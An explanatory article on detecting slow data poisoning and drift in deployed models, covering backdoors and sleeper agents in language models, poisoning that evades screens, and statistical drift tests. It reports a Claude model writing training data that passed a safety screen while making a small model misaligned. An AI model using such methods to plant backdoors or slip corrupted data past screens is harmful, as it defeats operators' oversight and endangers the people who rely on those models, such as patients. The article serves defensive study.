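# Detecting slow data corruption in deployed AI models: anomaly detection and repeated testing against trusted benchmarks

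## How a deployed model's data can be corrupted slowly

Slow data corruption is harmful change to the data that a machine-learning model learns from or works on, spread over many batches so that each one looks ordinary. It can come from an attacker or from a fault, such as a labelling tool that gets slightly worse every month. It mainly affects models that keep learning after release, because every update can introduce more bad data. Operators can detect it in two main ways, by monitoring the data and the model for anomalies or by repeatedly testing the model on a trusted benchmark. Such a benchmark is a set of questions that operators keep separate from the training pipeline and whose answers they have verified independently of it.

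Suppose a hospital network retrains its chest X-ray model every quarter on the images and diagnoses its hospitals have filed since the last update. Over two years, the model trains on a million images, including 250 that show pneumonia in patients of one demographic group but are labelled "healthy". A staff member filed them during ordinary work. This example combines two hypothetical cases from *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026). In one of those cases, the model begins to miss disease in certain groups, the errors resemble disparities that doctors already know about, and nobody finds the cause until an epidemiological review years later.

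Staff produce records, engineers train the model on a batch of them, and the hospitals start using the new version, whose readings then influence the next batch. If a radiologist accepts a wrong "healthy" reading from the model and files it as the diagnosis, the next training set contains a false label even though no attacker added one.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists three documented cases of attackers exploiting retraining loops. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users, after they corrupted it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail spam filter so that later malicious ones would get through. Someone also submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware to a virus-sharing platform until the VirusTotal service misclassified the whole ransomware family. All three attacks relied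 on a released model continuing to update. The attackers were not especially patient, though, since Tay was corrupted within a day and the Gmail campaign relied on volume. NIST also considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over the training process.

### Kinds of change and corruption

Drift is any change over time in the distribution of the data, whether natural or caused by someone. A bad flu season, for example, causes natural drift by raising the share of X-rays that show pneumonia. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns, as when a hospital employee labels sick patients' images as healthy.

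A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An X-ray model with a backdoor might read every image correctly except those with a small mark in one corner, which it always labels healthy. Ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor unless a test image has the mark.

Corruption also varies in reach. Broad corruption makes a model worse at nearly everything. For example, if a software fault randomly shuffled one large hospital's labels, the model's readings would get worse for every kind of patient. Targeted corruption changes a model's behaviour only on a narrow set of inputs, as with the missed pneumonias in a single demographic group. Targeted corruption is hard to detect from an average score. If the group accounts for 2% of pneumonia cases and the model starts to miss half of them, the share of all pneumonias it catches falls by only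 about one percentage point.

### Where bad data gets in

Developers train large language models on text scraped from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a corpus, 0.1% of which was corrupt, and then turned them into command-line agents with a clean procedure. The backdoor from pretraining was still there afterward. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model may inherit a backdoor from text it never saw.

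User feedback also becomes training data when developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to adjust it. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios, an insider plants 100 to 200 biased examples among the 1,000 to 5,000 that a hospital uses to adapt a clinical language model. That is 2% to 20% of the set, a far larger share than in the X-ray case. Abtahi and colleagues still expect the tampering to go unnoticed for months, because a model's bias towards certain drugs looks much like a doctor's preference for them.

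Corrupted data can also come from records that an organisation makes itself. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators can all add records in their normal work, without access to the model. Other AI tools increasingly write records too. For example, a medical scribe is software that turns a consultation into a written note. If a patient lies, the scribe will transcribe the lie, and the note will enter the archive as genuine clinical data. Retraining the scribe on its own notes can then reinforce the error.

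Something similar happens when developers train AI agents. They often have a strong agent perform tasks, then train a cheaper model on the record of what it did. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Malice in Agentland* that a person who controls only a web page or tool the strong agent uses can corrupt those records without touching the dataset. The safeguards they tried, including four guardrail models and a detector that examines weights, failed to detect or prevent the resulting behaviour.

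An organisation may also buy its dataset or download its model as a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. Nobody can read weights the way they read source code, and Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out in *Kerkoporta* (2026) that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors. Boisvert and colleagues found that a backdoor in a base model could survive further training on clean data. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) concludes that an attacker could plant a backdoor in clinical AI through a compromised model repository without touching the hospital's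 own systems.

Someone can corrupt a checkpoint by editing its weights, without using bad data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. According to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (2026), Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in the wild.

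### Why slowness helps an attacker

Two numbers describe how well a check works: its false alarm rate and its power. The false alarm rate is how often the check fires when nothing is wrong. A weekly check with a 5% rate will fire two or three times a year on clean data. Power is the probability that the check fires when a change of a given size is present, so a check with 80% power to detect a two-point loss of accuracy will miss one such loss in five. Making a check more sensitive usually increases its power but also causes more false alarms.

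If a tenth of all the X-rays in the example with 250 false labels show pneumonia, a quarterly batch of 125,000 images should contain about 12,500 pneumonia labels. Chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 106 (the square root of 125,000 × 0.1 × 0.9). If an engineer investigates any count more than 1.96 standard deviations from 12,500, the false alarm rate is 5%.

If all 250 false labels arrive in one quarter, they lower the count by 2.4 standard deviations, and the check has about a 65% chance of detecting them. If they are spread evenly over eight quarters, they lower each count by about 31, or 0.3 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm in any one quarter is then about 6%, only slightly higher than with no attack. Counting labels is one of the crudest checks, and a better one would include the images. But the calculation also makes detection look easier than it is,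 because it allows only for chance variation, while real batches also vary for many other reasons, including the season and the arrival of new scanners.

Pooling data from many sources dilutes corruption in much the same way. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 50 institutions that contribute 20,000 samples each, one of which sends 250 poisoned ones. The poisoned samples make up 0.025% of the pool, which they call entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection. That may be right for the pool, but if each contributor's data were checked separately, the poisoned samples would make up more than 1% of that one institution's data, about fifty times their share of the pool.

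Slow change can also shift the reference data, which are the data a check compares new data with. The reference can be fixed, such as the first quarter's records, or sliding, such as the previous quarter's records. Suppose a faulty labelling tool lowers the share of pneumonia labels by 0.1 percentage points every quarter, from 10% to 9.2% over eight quarters. Two batches of this size typically differ by about 0.12 points by chance, so a check against the previous quarter is unlikely to detect the change at any step, and each bad batch becomes the reference for the next. Compared with the first quarter, the final gap is more than six times the typical chance difference. However, patients, equipment and diseases also change for reasons unrelated to corruption, and a check with a fixed reference will eventually raise an alarm over those changes too.

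### How long corruption might go unnoticed

Health care identified the threat earlier than some other sectors. In November 2025 the cybersecurity group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations, listed model poisoning and data corruption as threats that need dedicated defences, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026). It is harder to estimate how long an attack would go unnoticed.

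Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and used them to construct eight hypothetical attack scenarios for health care. They estimated the delays in these scenarios by expert judgment, not from observed incidents.

| System | Who might corrupt it | Estimated delay before detection | Authors' confidence in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
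| Clinical language model | Insider with access to feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduling agent | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology classifier trained jointly by several sites | One compromised institution | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Medical scribe and the models that learn from its notes | Coordinated group of fake patients | More than 1 year, or never | Low |
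| Organ transplant allocation | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Triage of intensive-care beds and ventilators in a crisis | Insider with access to past crisis records | More than 1 year | Low |
| Commercial medical foundation model | State actor, vendor insider or competitor | More than 1 year | Medium |

The paper gives these delays as commonly 6 to 12 months, and possibly years in distributed or privacy-constrained settings. But the delay exceeds a year in five of its eight scenarios, and elsewhere the paper gives 6 to 24 months for a backdoored system that has passed standard validation. Its projections of harm to patients simply assume detection within 12 to 24 months. A hospital could not use any of these figures to decide how often to test its model.

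The reasons behind the ranking are more persuasive than the figures in months. Transplant outcomes take years to appear, and the United States performs only about 40,000 transplants annually, so a small bias against one group would take a long time to become statistically significant. When several institutions jointly train a model without sharing records, nobody can inspect everyone's data. Privacy law makes detection harder still, because finding a coordinated group of fake patients means comparing records across patients, and many institutions avoid doing that on a large scale for fear of breaking the rules. The paper describes the American and European rules as practical hurdles rather than absolute legal barriers.

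The evidence that such attacks are feasible is firmer, but it comes from the laboratory. A few hundred poisoned samples were enough in the cited experiments, though many of these used standard image or text benchmarks instead of clinical systems. The published work covered language models of up to 13 billion parameters, and hospitals now use much larger ones.

### Where a check can be placed

An operator can look for corruption in the incoming batch, the data stream, the retrained model and the served model.

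Engineers can check each incoming batch of records before the model learns from it. Corruption is easiest to deal with at this stage, because they can leave out a suspicious record and have nothing to repair. In the hospital example, however, the check has to find about 31 bad images among 125,000, and it does not protect against a backdoor that arrived in a downloaded checkpoint.

The operator compares batches of incoming data over time, so that small shifts in the same direction add up to a detectable change. This check is well suited to catching the deteriorating labelling tool, but much less suited to catching a handful of false labels in one demographic group, because they may never move any overall statistic far enough to be noticed.

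Testing the retrained model on a trusted benchmark before release can catch corruption regardless of how it entered, because scraped text, biased feedback and edited weights can all cause wrong answers. The test works only if the benchmark contains questions that the corruption affects. This is a serious limitation with backdoors, since the person who writes the questions does not know the trigger.

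The served model, the one users reach, can differ from the version that engineers tested because a vendor has updated it or someone has altered the file after the tests. A hospital that rents its model from a vendor may have no access to the training data or the weights. In that case, the only check it can run for itself is to send the served model questions and examine the answers.

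## Screening new training data before the model learns from it

Engineers screen a batch by scoring how unusual each record looks and setting aside those that score above a threshold. In the hospital example, about 31 of the 125,000 images in a quarterly batch are bad. Suppose a screen catches 90% of bad images and has a 1% false alarm rate. It would flag about 28 bad images and 1,250 good ones, so about 98% of the images a radiologist re-reads would be fine. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of good images flagged to about 125, but the screen would usually catch fewer bad ones.

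### Scoring a single record

The simplest score is a record's distance from the centre of its class. A neural network can turn each image into a list of numbers, which engineers treat as a point in space, with similar images close together. They average the points for trusted images labelled "healthy" to find the centre of that class, then measure how far each new image with that label lies from it. If 99% of the trusted images are within 5 units of the centre, they might flag anything farther out. A pneumonia image mislabelled as healthy might lie 7 units away if the disease is advanced but only 4 if it is mild, so the screen would miss the mild case.

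Engineers can also look for unusual loss, which measures how badly a model's prediction fits a record. For a classifier, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If a trusted model gives "healthy" a probability of 95% and the label is "healthy", the loss is 0.05. If the probability is 5%, the loss is 3.0, and somebody should check the label. Rare cases with correct labels also have high losses, so a screen that drops every high-loss record will remove some of the cases the model most needs to learn from. If engineers score records with the latest version of the model, and it has already learned from earlier bad batches, the loss on the same kind of false label will shrink every quarter.

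Spectral signatures are traces that poisoned images leave in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each input. To look for them, engineers train a throwaway model on the suspect data. For each class, they record every image's activations h, subtract the class average h̄, and find the direction v along which the activations vary most. Each image's score is (v · (h − h̄))², the square of its distance from the average along that direction, and the engineers remove the highest-scoring images. This works best when many poisoned images share a trigger, because the model learns a strong internal feature for the trigger, which moves those images away from the average in the same direction along v.

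Spectral signatures are poorly suited to detecting slow corruption, though. If 31 of about 112,500 "healthy" images are poisoned, their cluster must lie roughly 60 standard deviations from the rest before it adds as much variance as ordinary differences between patients or scanners. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal brittle, because methods based on nearest neighbours, training loss and dimensionality reduction all depend on the training data or the model. An attacker who changes the data can therefore also change the standard engineers use to judge it.

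### Trial training

Engineers can screen a record by training on it and checking whether the model gets worse. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed this method for email and called it Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Engineers train one model on trusted data and another on the same data plus the candidate record, then compare the two on clean test data. If the record lowers accuracy by more than a threshold, they reject it. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes setting this threshold by observing how much harm individual training records do on average.

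Suppose a hospital has 2,000 trusted X-rays for training and another 1,000 for testing, 100 of which show pneumonia. A model trained only on the trusted set classifies 900 of the test images correctly. The engineers then retrain the model 20 times, each time on the trusted set plus a different known-good batch of 50 X-rays. The scores average 900 with a standard deviation of 4. They decide to reject any batch that brings the score below 892, which gives a false alarm rate of about 2%.

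| New batch of 50 X-rays | Test images read correctly | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | 897 | Accept |
| Records with labels shuffled by a software fault | 871 | Reject |
| Records with ten pneumonias from one demographic group labelled "healthy" | 898 | Accept |

The third batch passes because only two of the 100 pneumonia cases in the test set come from that group, so a model that misses both gets only two more answers wrong.

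*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes a variant that measures only the effect on a chosen target. If the engineers tested on 100 pneumonia cases from the affected group, and the number read correctly fell from 85 to 50, they would reject the batch. But they would need to know which group to test. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* also objects that the variant assumes the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to misclassify.

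RONI also requires a lot of computation, because the number of models to train grows in proportion to the number of records. Testing a quarterly batch one image at a time would take 125,000 training runs. Testing it in groups of 50 would take 2,500, but most of the bad images would then share a group with 49 good ones, and the effect of one false label would probably be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs.

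The method needs trusted data too. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) considered it an open question whether a small trusted set could defeat attackers without also causing engineers to reject good records that look different. They also warned that such defences are particularly vulnerable if an attacker gets bad records into the trusted set, for instance by labelling them correctly so that a human reviewer would approve them. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that many defences assume a clean set is available and need it to be highly pure. If corruption began two years ago, a hospital that built its trusted set from last year's records would have corrupted records in it.

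Some methods don't need clean validation data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning defences, lists several that limit the influence of suspicious records during training. In another approach, called Micromodels, engineers train a separate classifier on the data from each time period and evaluate all of them on the training set. If an attack lasted one month, the classifier from that month should disagree with the others. But if the corruption is spread evenly over two years, every classifier has learned from some of it, so comparing them is much less useful.

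### Two learned detectors

Security companies face a similar problem with malware classifiers, which label files as malicious or benign. Software changes constantly, so operators may also run a drift detector, such as CADE or Transcendent, to pick out files unlike those in the training set.

CADE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the file from that list. Training pulls files of the same class together in the compressed space and pushes different classes apart. For a new file, let d be the distance to the centre of a class and m the median of that distance among the class's training files. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, give the anomaly score for the class as

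A = |d − m| / (b × m),

where b is a fixed constant. CADE's original version divides by a multiple of the median absolute deviation instead, which is the typical gap between a training file's distance and m.

CADE computes A for every class and uses the lowest value as the file's overall score. Suppose b is 1.5. If a file is 8 units from the benign centre and the median is 2, its benign score is 6/3, or 2. If it is 7.5 units from the malware centre and the median there is 3, its malware score is 4.5/4.5, or 1, so its overall score is 1. Using the lowest score suits the search for new kinds of file, but it is poorly suited to finding false labels. A pneumonia image labelled healthy will have a low overall score because it is still a typical pneumonia image. To catch the false label, engineers would have to use the image's score for the healthy class.

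Transcendent uses a conformal p-value, which ranks a new record among known ones. For a class with n training files,

p = (number of those files at least as dissimilar to the class as the new file) / n.

If 30 of 1,000 benign training files are at least as unusual as the new file, the new file's p-value for the benign class is 0.03. Transcendent calls the p-value for the predicted class the file's credibility. The file's confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. If the classifier predicts "benign" and the malware p-value is 0.2, the credibility is 0.03 and the confidence is 0.8. Multiplying them gives a combined score of 0.024. Low combined scores indicate drift.

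In the version that Yang and colleagues tested, similarity depends on how far a file is from a boundary between the two classes. A very unusual file can therefore count as typically benign if it is far enough from the boundary on the benign side, even though CADE would flag it for being far from the benign centre.

### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Researchers had already shown that attackers could fool malware classifiers, but an operator who also runs a drift detector may catch files that the classifier misses. Yang and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, attacked the classifier and the detector at once. They trained on files from two public collections, using 4,741 malicious and 17,565 benign files from Bodmas and 4,542 malicious and 40,947 benign Android apps from Androzoo. The simulated attacker knew 10% of these training files but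 lacked full access to the operator's models.

In most experiments, an analyst inspected the 500 most drifted files from a later month. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled a malicious file benign and the drift detector ranked it too low for the analyst to see. This is a lot of checking, since 500 files were 8% of the month's Bodmas files and 12% of its Androzoo files. At the 8% rate, a hospital would have to re-read 10,000 X-rays from its quarterly batch.

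Most attacks on the classifier alone succeeded. When the researchers modified malicious files without poisoning the training data, 71% to 79% got past the classifier at the smallest permitted change, and about 95% to 100% at the largest. They also tested backdoor poisoning that left every training label correct. Adding 100 poisoned files to Bodmas, fewer than one for every 200 original training files, made the classifier pass 87% to 100% of malicious files carrying the trigger. With 500 poisoned files on Androzoo, it passed over 99%.

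Adding a drift detector changed which attacks worked. Larger changes to a file generally helped it get past the classifier, but they could also make it look unlike anything in CADE's training set, so the rate of evading both sometimes fell as the changes grew. On Bodmas, Transcendent was much easier to evade when it measured similarity using the ordinary classifier's internal representations than when it used an autoencoder like CADE's, which is trained to separate the classes.

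More poisoned training files could also lower the combined success rate. The researchers attribute this to crowding: the autoencoder has to tell the poisoned files apart to reconstruct them, but it has limited room near the benign centre, so it places files with the trigger farther out. In one Bodmas setting with the smaller autoencoder, the average distance of files with the trigger from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With the larger autoencoder, however, the distance fell slightly in all three settings. Crowding offers little protection against slow corruption, because a patient attacker would add few files.

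The study also shows that flagging a file does not necessarily keep it out of training. The operator retrains on the files that the detector flags as most drifted, since they contain the most new information. An analyst who inspects a poisoned but harmless program will correctly label it benign, and the poisoned file then enters the training set.

### Must effective poisoning be detectable?

Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) claim in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that a defender can always detect a poisoning attack if it is effective. They consider attacks that alter some training inputs and their labels, for example by adding a small coloured square to images and labelling them "airliner". Their argument again uses conformal p-values, this time to measure how well each possible label fits an input, given a particular dataset.

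Take an image with the trigger. Let D be the clean dataset and P the poisoned one. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack empirically (1 − r)-effective at that image if it meets two conditions:

- Under D, the attacker's label has a p-value below r and below that of the original label.
- Under P, the attacker's label has a p-value above r, while every other label has one of at most r.

The Conformal Separability Test checks whether any label for an image is plausible under both datasets. For each label, it takes the smaller of the two p-values, then finds the largest of these minimums. If the result is no greater than a threshold ε, no label is plausible under both datasets, and the test flags the image.

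Suppose an X-ray of pneumonia has a small mark in the corner. Under the clean data, "pneumonia" has a p-value of 0.60 and "healthy" has 0.02. Under the poisoned data, the p-values are 0.01 and 0.70. The smaller value for each label is 0.01 for "pneumonia" and 0.02 for "healthy". The test result is the larger of these two, 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the test flags the image. The attack also meets the definition of effective when r is 0.05.

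Such disagreement should be rare on clean data. If the test image comes from the same source as both datasets, each set of plausible labels will omit the true label at most 5% of the time, so both will contain it at least 90% of the time. This limits false alarms to 10%. Esfandiari and colleagues give a slightly tighter bound of 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε = 0.05, but their proof assumes that the two sequences of data are independent. This assumption cannot generally hold because both sequences include the same test image. The 10% bound does not need it.

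The theorem is less reassuring than the claim suggests because it defines "effective" narrowly. An attack counts only if it makes the plausible labels under the two datasets completely different, which is exactly what the test checks for. The defender also needs a clean dataset for comparison and has to run the test on an image with the trigger. Engineers could run it on every image in a suspect batch, since the poisoned ones would carry the trigger, but they would have to train a model on that batch first. A flagged image is not necessarily poisoned. For example, if a new scanner makes the new data differ from the clean data, the false alarm bound no longer applies.

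Esfandiari and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table gives their results at a threshold of 0.05.

| Dataset | Share of training data poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
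| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test became much better at finding poisoned images as the attacks became more successful, which supports the idea behind it. But at the lowest poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attack still worked on 69% of images, and the test missed nearly half of the poisoned ones. The researchers also chose new images to poison on each pass through the training data, so the model saw more distinct poisoned images than the poisoning rates suggest.

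Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not cover an attacker who adds genuine, correctly labelled records to create a misleading correlation, and that it wrongly counts an attack as ineffective if the altered training records have a different label from the one the attacker wants the model to produce. They still tried the test on one suchbeyond-scope attack, Witches' Brew, which makes small changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies a different, unaltered image. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, and the test had a 9% miss rate and a 3% false alarm rate. The definition also applies only to classifiers with a finite set of labels, so it does not cover a language model that writes free text.

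### Data made to pass the screen

A screen that works against existing attacks may fail against an attacker who knows about it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed this in 2018 with three attacks that could each get past a broad range of data-cleaning defences. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, notes that such defences had previously worked against some attacks designed without defences in mind.

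In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) studied what happens as an attacker makes poisoned data more like clean data. A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action, and a robot can use it to plan. The researchers took models trained on a million clean steps and updated them on 5,000 more, altering up to 10% of the new steps. They then applied a loss-based screen, which compares each recorded next step with a clean reference model's prediction and treats steps with large prediction errors as suspicious.

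One version of the screen used CUSUM, a method that adds up small excesses in prediction error over each sequence of steps. Its AUC is the probability that a poisoned sequence scores higher than a clean one, and guessing gives 0.5. On a simulated pushing task, AUC was 0.864 when the attacker put little weight on staying close to clean data and 0.509 when the attacker put a lot of weight on it. The share of poisoned sequences detected fell from 40% to 8%, with a false alarm rate of 6% in both cases. On a simulated walking task, the share detected fell from 20% to 10%, which was no better than the false alarm rate for that task.

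The harder-to-detect data still lowered average scores, by 8% on the robot's pushing task (from 1,784 to 1,641) and by 25% on a task in which a simulated dog runs. Attacks were generally weaker when the corrupted data stayed close to clean data, so even a screen that an attacker can get past may limit the harm.

The researchers also tried discarding the 20% of steps with the largest errors during training. On the walking task, this made the attack more damaging. The average score was 521 without the discarding and 183 with it, although both figures varied by more than 300 between episodes. The researchers suspect that the poisoned steps caused the defence to throw out clean ones.

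These experiments favoured the attacker, who in the main tests knew the original model's weights and loss function. The screen used the original model as its reference, so the attacker could match the poisoned data to the errors the defender would measure. A defender with a separate, secret reference model might do better. Hu and colleagues do not claim that their poisoned data would pass every detector.

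AI may also be able to find such data without human designers. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that a Claude model, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned.

### Why testing each batch separately can fail

Trial training on a new batch alone can miss poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a poisoned batch with little or no effect by itself can create a backdoor when the training set also contains clean data.

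In one experiment, researchers had a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, write 5,000 lists of numbers. The copy was instructed to answer in German, and each request for a list included the name Michael. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the lists, which contained no German, and the resulting model never answered in German. When they trained it on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael and never did so for other names. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not produce this effect.

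| Experiment | Trigger | Unwanted behaviour, poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | The name Michael | 0% | 72% |
| Old-fashioned bird names | The name Michael | 8% | 72% |
| Examples of gaming a test | A particular instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled handwritten digits | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row shows the rate of misaligned answers in general, which was 4.3% for the original model. In the digit experiment, the researchers counted how often a classifier mistook digits with a white patch for a 7, using digits they had never poisoned.

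Clarke and colleagues think that the clean data lead the model to associate the unwanted behaviour with the trigger rather than the task. The two always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model could associate the behaviour with either. Without clean data, it mostly associates the behaviour with the task, and the behaviour does not carry over to ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the trigger or the behaviour, which indicates that the task is not the cause.

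They express this in a simple regression model. The fraction of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76. The equation reproduces the general pattern but does not explain why enough poisoned data sometimes worked without clean data.

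This is a serious problem for anyone who tests a batch by training on it alone. RONI does somewhat better because it adds the candidate to trusted data, but that data may not resemble the poisoned task closely enough. In the number experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to 0%. Testing records one at a time would not help, since Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. Even a trial on the right mixture would miss the backdoor unless the test questions contained the trigger.

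A safer trial would therefore combine the new batch with the other records the model will train on, including batches the engineers accepted earlier. A hospital that approved a harmless-looking batch in January might need to test it again after adding matching clean records in April. However, Clarke and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data within a single training run, so their experiments do not show that clean data arriving in a later update would activate the earlier poison. They also used small models and did not test pretraining. They suggest removing or standardising features that identify the data's source, such as templates and tags, before mixing sources, but have not tested whether this prevents the effect.

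## Testing whether the data stream has drifted

Engineers can also compare whole batches of data, which can reveal drift that they might miss by judging records one at a time. A drift test measures how much a new batch differs from the reference data and how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that when people copy a language model by sending it many queries, every query can look plausible while the traffic as a whole moves away from normal.

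### What engineers can watch

| Signal | In the hospital example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Patients' ages, image brightness, share of labels that say "pneumonia" | Only the records |
| Embeddings | The list of numbers a neural network computes to represent each image | A network that stays the same from batch to batch |
| Predictions and confidence | Share of images the model reads as pneumonia, and how sure it is | Running a model on the batch |
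| Errors | Share of readings that turn out to be wrong | True diagnoses, which may arrive weeks later |

If the hospital computes embeddings or predictions with its newest model, they will change after every retraining even if the patients don't. To test the data for drift, engineers should compute them with a frozen copy of the model.

Language models provide similar signals. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a monitor for a language model that chooses among options. The monitor records how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, the gap between the two most probable options, and how far the input's embedding is from those of a pool of normal inputs. It also compares the model's last 50 choices with their usual frequencies. These signals need no extra runs of the model. Testing whether the choice changes when the options are reordered doubles the computation needed for scoring,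 so the researchers did this only for their 0.6-billion-parameter model.

Most operators of language-model applications grade the outputs instead, often with a second language model as the judge, according to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026). Privacy rules may also stop engineers from reading what users write. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) reports on a system that monitors only structured descriptions of the text and is used in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

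### Three ways to compare two batches

Suppose the frozen X-ray model gives each image a probability of pneumonia, and engineers sort the results into three bands.

| Probability of pneumonia | Reference batch | New batch |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% |
| Medium | 20% | 25% |
| High | 10% | 15% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares cumulative shares. If F(x) is the share of a batch with values at or below x, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two batches:

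D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|.

At the top of the low band, the shares are 60% and 70%, so D is at least 0.10. For batches of n and m records, chance alone pushes D above about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(n × m)) only 5% of the time. With 1,000 images in each batch, that threshold is 0.061, so the test raises an alarm. It misses the shift with 100 in each, because the threshold rises to 0.19. With 125,000 in each, the threshold falls to 0.005, so the test would also detect many shifts too small to matter.

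The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, compares the share of records in each band. If q is a band's share of the reference batch and p its share of the new one,

PSI = sum over bands of (p − q) × ln(p/q).

The three bands contribute 0.0154, 0.0112 and 0.0203, for a total PSI of about 0.047. By the usual convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces these thresholds to a credit-scoring textbook by Lewis. Under this convention, the hospital would ignore this shift at any batch size.

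*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) points out that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because their error rates depend on the number of bands and records. It recommends Yurdakul and Naranjo's 2021 correction, which multiplies the PSI by n × m/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of records in the two batches. The result is compared with a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. For three bands, the 5% cut-off is 5.99. With 100 images in each batch, the result is 2.3, which could easily be chance, but with 1,000 in each it is 23, which is unlikely to be chance.

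PSI has no upper limit, so a band that was almost empty in the reference can dominate the total. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that a related measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, cannot exceed ln 2, but it is less sensitive to shifts.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many numbers at once, which makes it suitable for embeddings. Engineers first choose a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two records. A common one is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. Then

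MMD² = A + B − 2C,

where A is the average similarity between two different reference records, B is the same for new records, and C is the average similarity between a reference record and a new one. If A is 0.50, B is 0.52 and C is 0.47, then MMD² is 0.08. To find out if that is large, engineers pool the two batches, divide the records at random into groups of the original sizes, and recompute the value perhaps 1,000 times. They raise an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

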